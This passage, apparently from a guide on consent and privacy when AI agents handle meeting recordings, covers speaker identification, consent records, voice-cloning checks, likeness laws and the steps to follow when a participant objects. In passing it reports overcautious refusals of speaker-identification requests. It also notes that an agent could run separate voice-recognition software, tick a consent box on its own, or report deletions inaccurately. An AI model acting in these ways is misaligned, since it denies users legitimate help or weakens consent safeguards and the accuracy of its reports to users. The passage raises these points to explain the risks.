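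Developers also train models not to identify people from their faces or voices. In tests OpenAI published in 2024, GPT-4o, which later models have since replaced, was asked to identify speakers. It refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, but answered only 83% of those it should have answered, such as a request to name the speaker of a famous quotation. A refusal limits only what the model tells the user, so it doesn't stop an agent from running a separate voice-recognition program in its sandbox, or from working out a name when someone says "thanks, Priya".

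A consent record attached to the recording could list who agreed, to which uses, until when, and how to withdraw. ISO's 2023 technical specification TS 27560 defines a standard structure for such records. If one participant in a call had agreed only to its use for writing minutes, the agent's software could then block the upload of that call to a service that trains on data. Content Credentials can include a similar statement about AI training, but the signature shows who made the statement, not whether everyone in the recording agreed with it. The record also has to reach every program that uses the recording, including any that receives only the transcript.

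### Copying a voice or a face

Copying a voice needs its own permission because the copy can be made to say things the person never said. A 40-minute call contains far more speech than many voice-cloning services need. Suppose the user asks for an audio version of the minutes in the sales director's voice. She agreed to the meeting and perhaps to the minutes, but colleagues who hear the clip might think she recorded it and approved every figure.

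Some voice-cloning services ask the speaker to read a consent statement aloud, then compare that recording with the voice sample to be cloned. Requiring a new recording makes it harder to clone someone from an old one, although an attacker might generate the statement with another cloning tool. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had consented. Those four relied on the user's word, which typically meant ticking a box, and an agent with access to the product could do that itself.

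Legislators have started to treat voice and likeness separately from recording:

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act has protected people's voices against unauthorised commercial copying since July 2024. It can also apply to companies whose tools are mainly for making unauthorised copies.
- Since January 2025, California has refused to enforce certain contracts that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. This applies if the contract doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate the terms.
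- The US Take It Down Act, from May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

None of these laws was written for a cloned voice in an internal memo, so the sales director might have to rely on employment, privacy or data-protection law instead. An agent can avoid the problem by reading the minutes in a standard voice.

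### When someone objects after the minutes are sent

Suppose a freelance designer on the recorded call makes a careless remark about the supplier 31 minutes in. The agent includes the remark in the minutes, and the user sends them to eight people. Two days later, the designer writes that she never agreed to have an AI company process her voice, and asks the user to delete everything.

She has no account with the provider, so the user has to do most of the work:

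1. Stop further use. The user pauses any scheduled task that reads the recording and turns off training for the account if it was on.
2. Find the copies. These include the upload, the chat, the transcript, the agent's memory, any shared folder and the eight emails.
3. Check whether the company has to keep anything. If a dispute with the supplier is likely, the original may be evidence. The company can then restrict access to it instead of deleting it.
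4. Delete the other copies at the provider, starting with the memory, since the agent might otherwise use it in the next task.
5. Send corrected minutes without her remark, and ask the recipients to delete the first version.
6. Tell her what the company deleted, what it kept and why, and what it can't retrieve.

Her legal position depends on where she is and what she was told. If the meeting program announced the recording and she stayed, she probably consented to the recording under California's rules, but she may not have agreed to the AI analysis. If there was no announcement, deleting the file limits the harm but doesn't undo the recording. In Illinois, a missing written release would matter only if someone made a voiceprint, and deletion wouldn't undo that violation.

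Under the GDPR, if the company relied on legitimate interests to use her data, it must stop when she objects, unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. If it erases her data, it must also tell the recipients, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Eight emails are easy to trace, so telling their recipients should take little effort. But the company may have good reason to keep the team's decision about prices in the minutes, even if she was in the room when they made it.

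The agent can help by listing the recipients and searching its memory for her name. The user should check the provider's settings and the shared folders directly rather than rely on the agent's report that everything is gone.

If a meeting participant contacts the provider herself, it may be unable to tell which recordings she is in. It could compare a sample of her voice with stored calls, but that would create the kind of voiceprint she may be objecting to. It would be better to ask her for the meeting date and the organiser's name, since the organiser can confirm from the invitation list that she was there.
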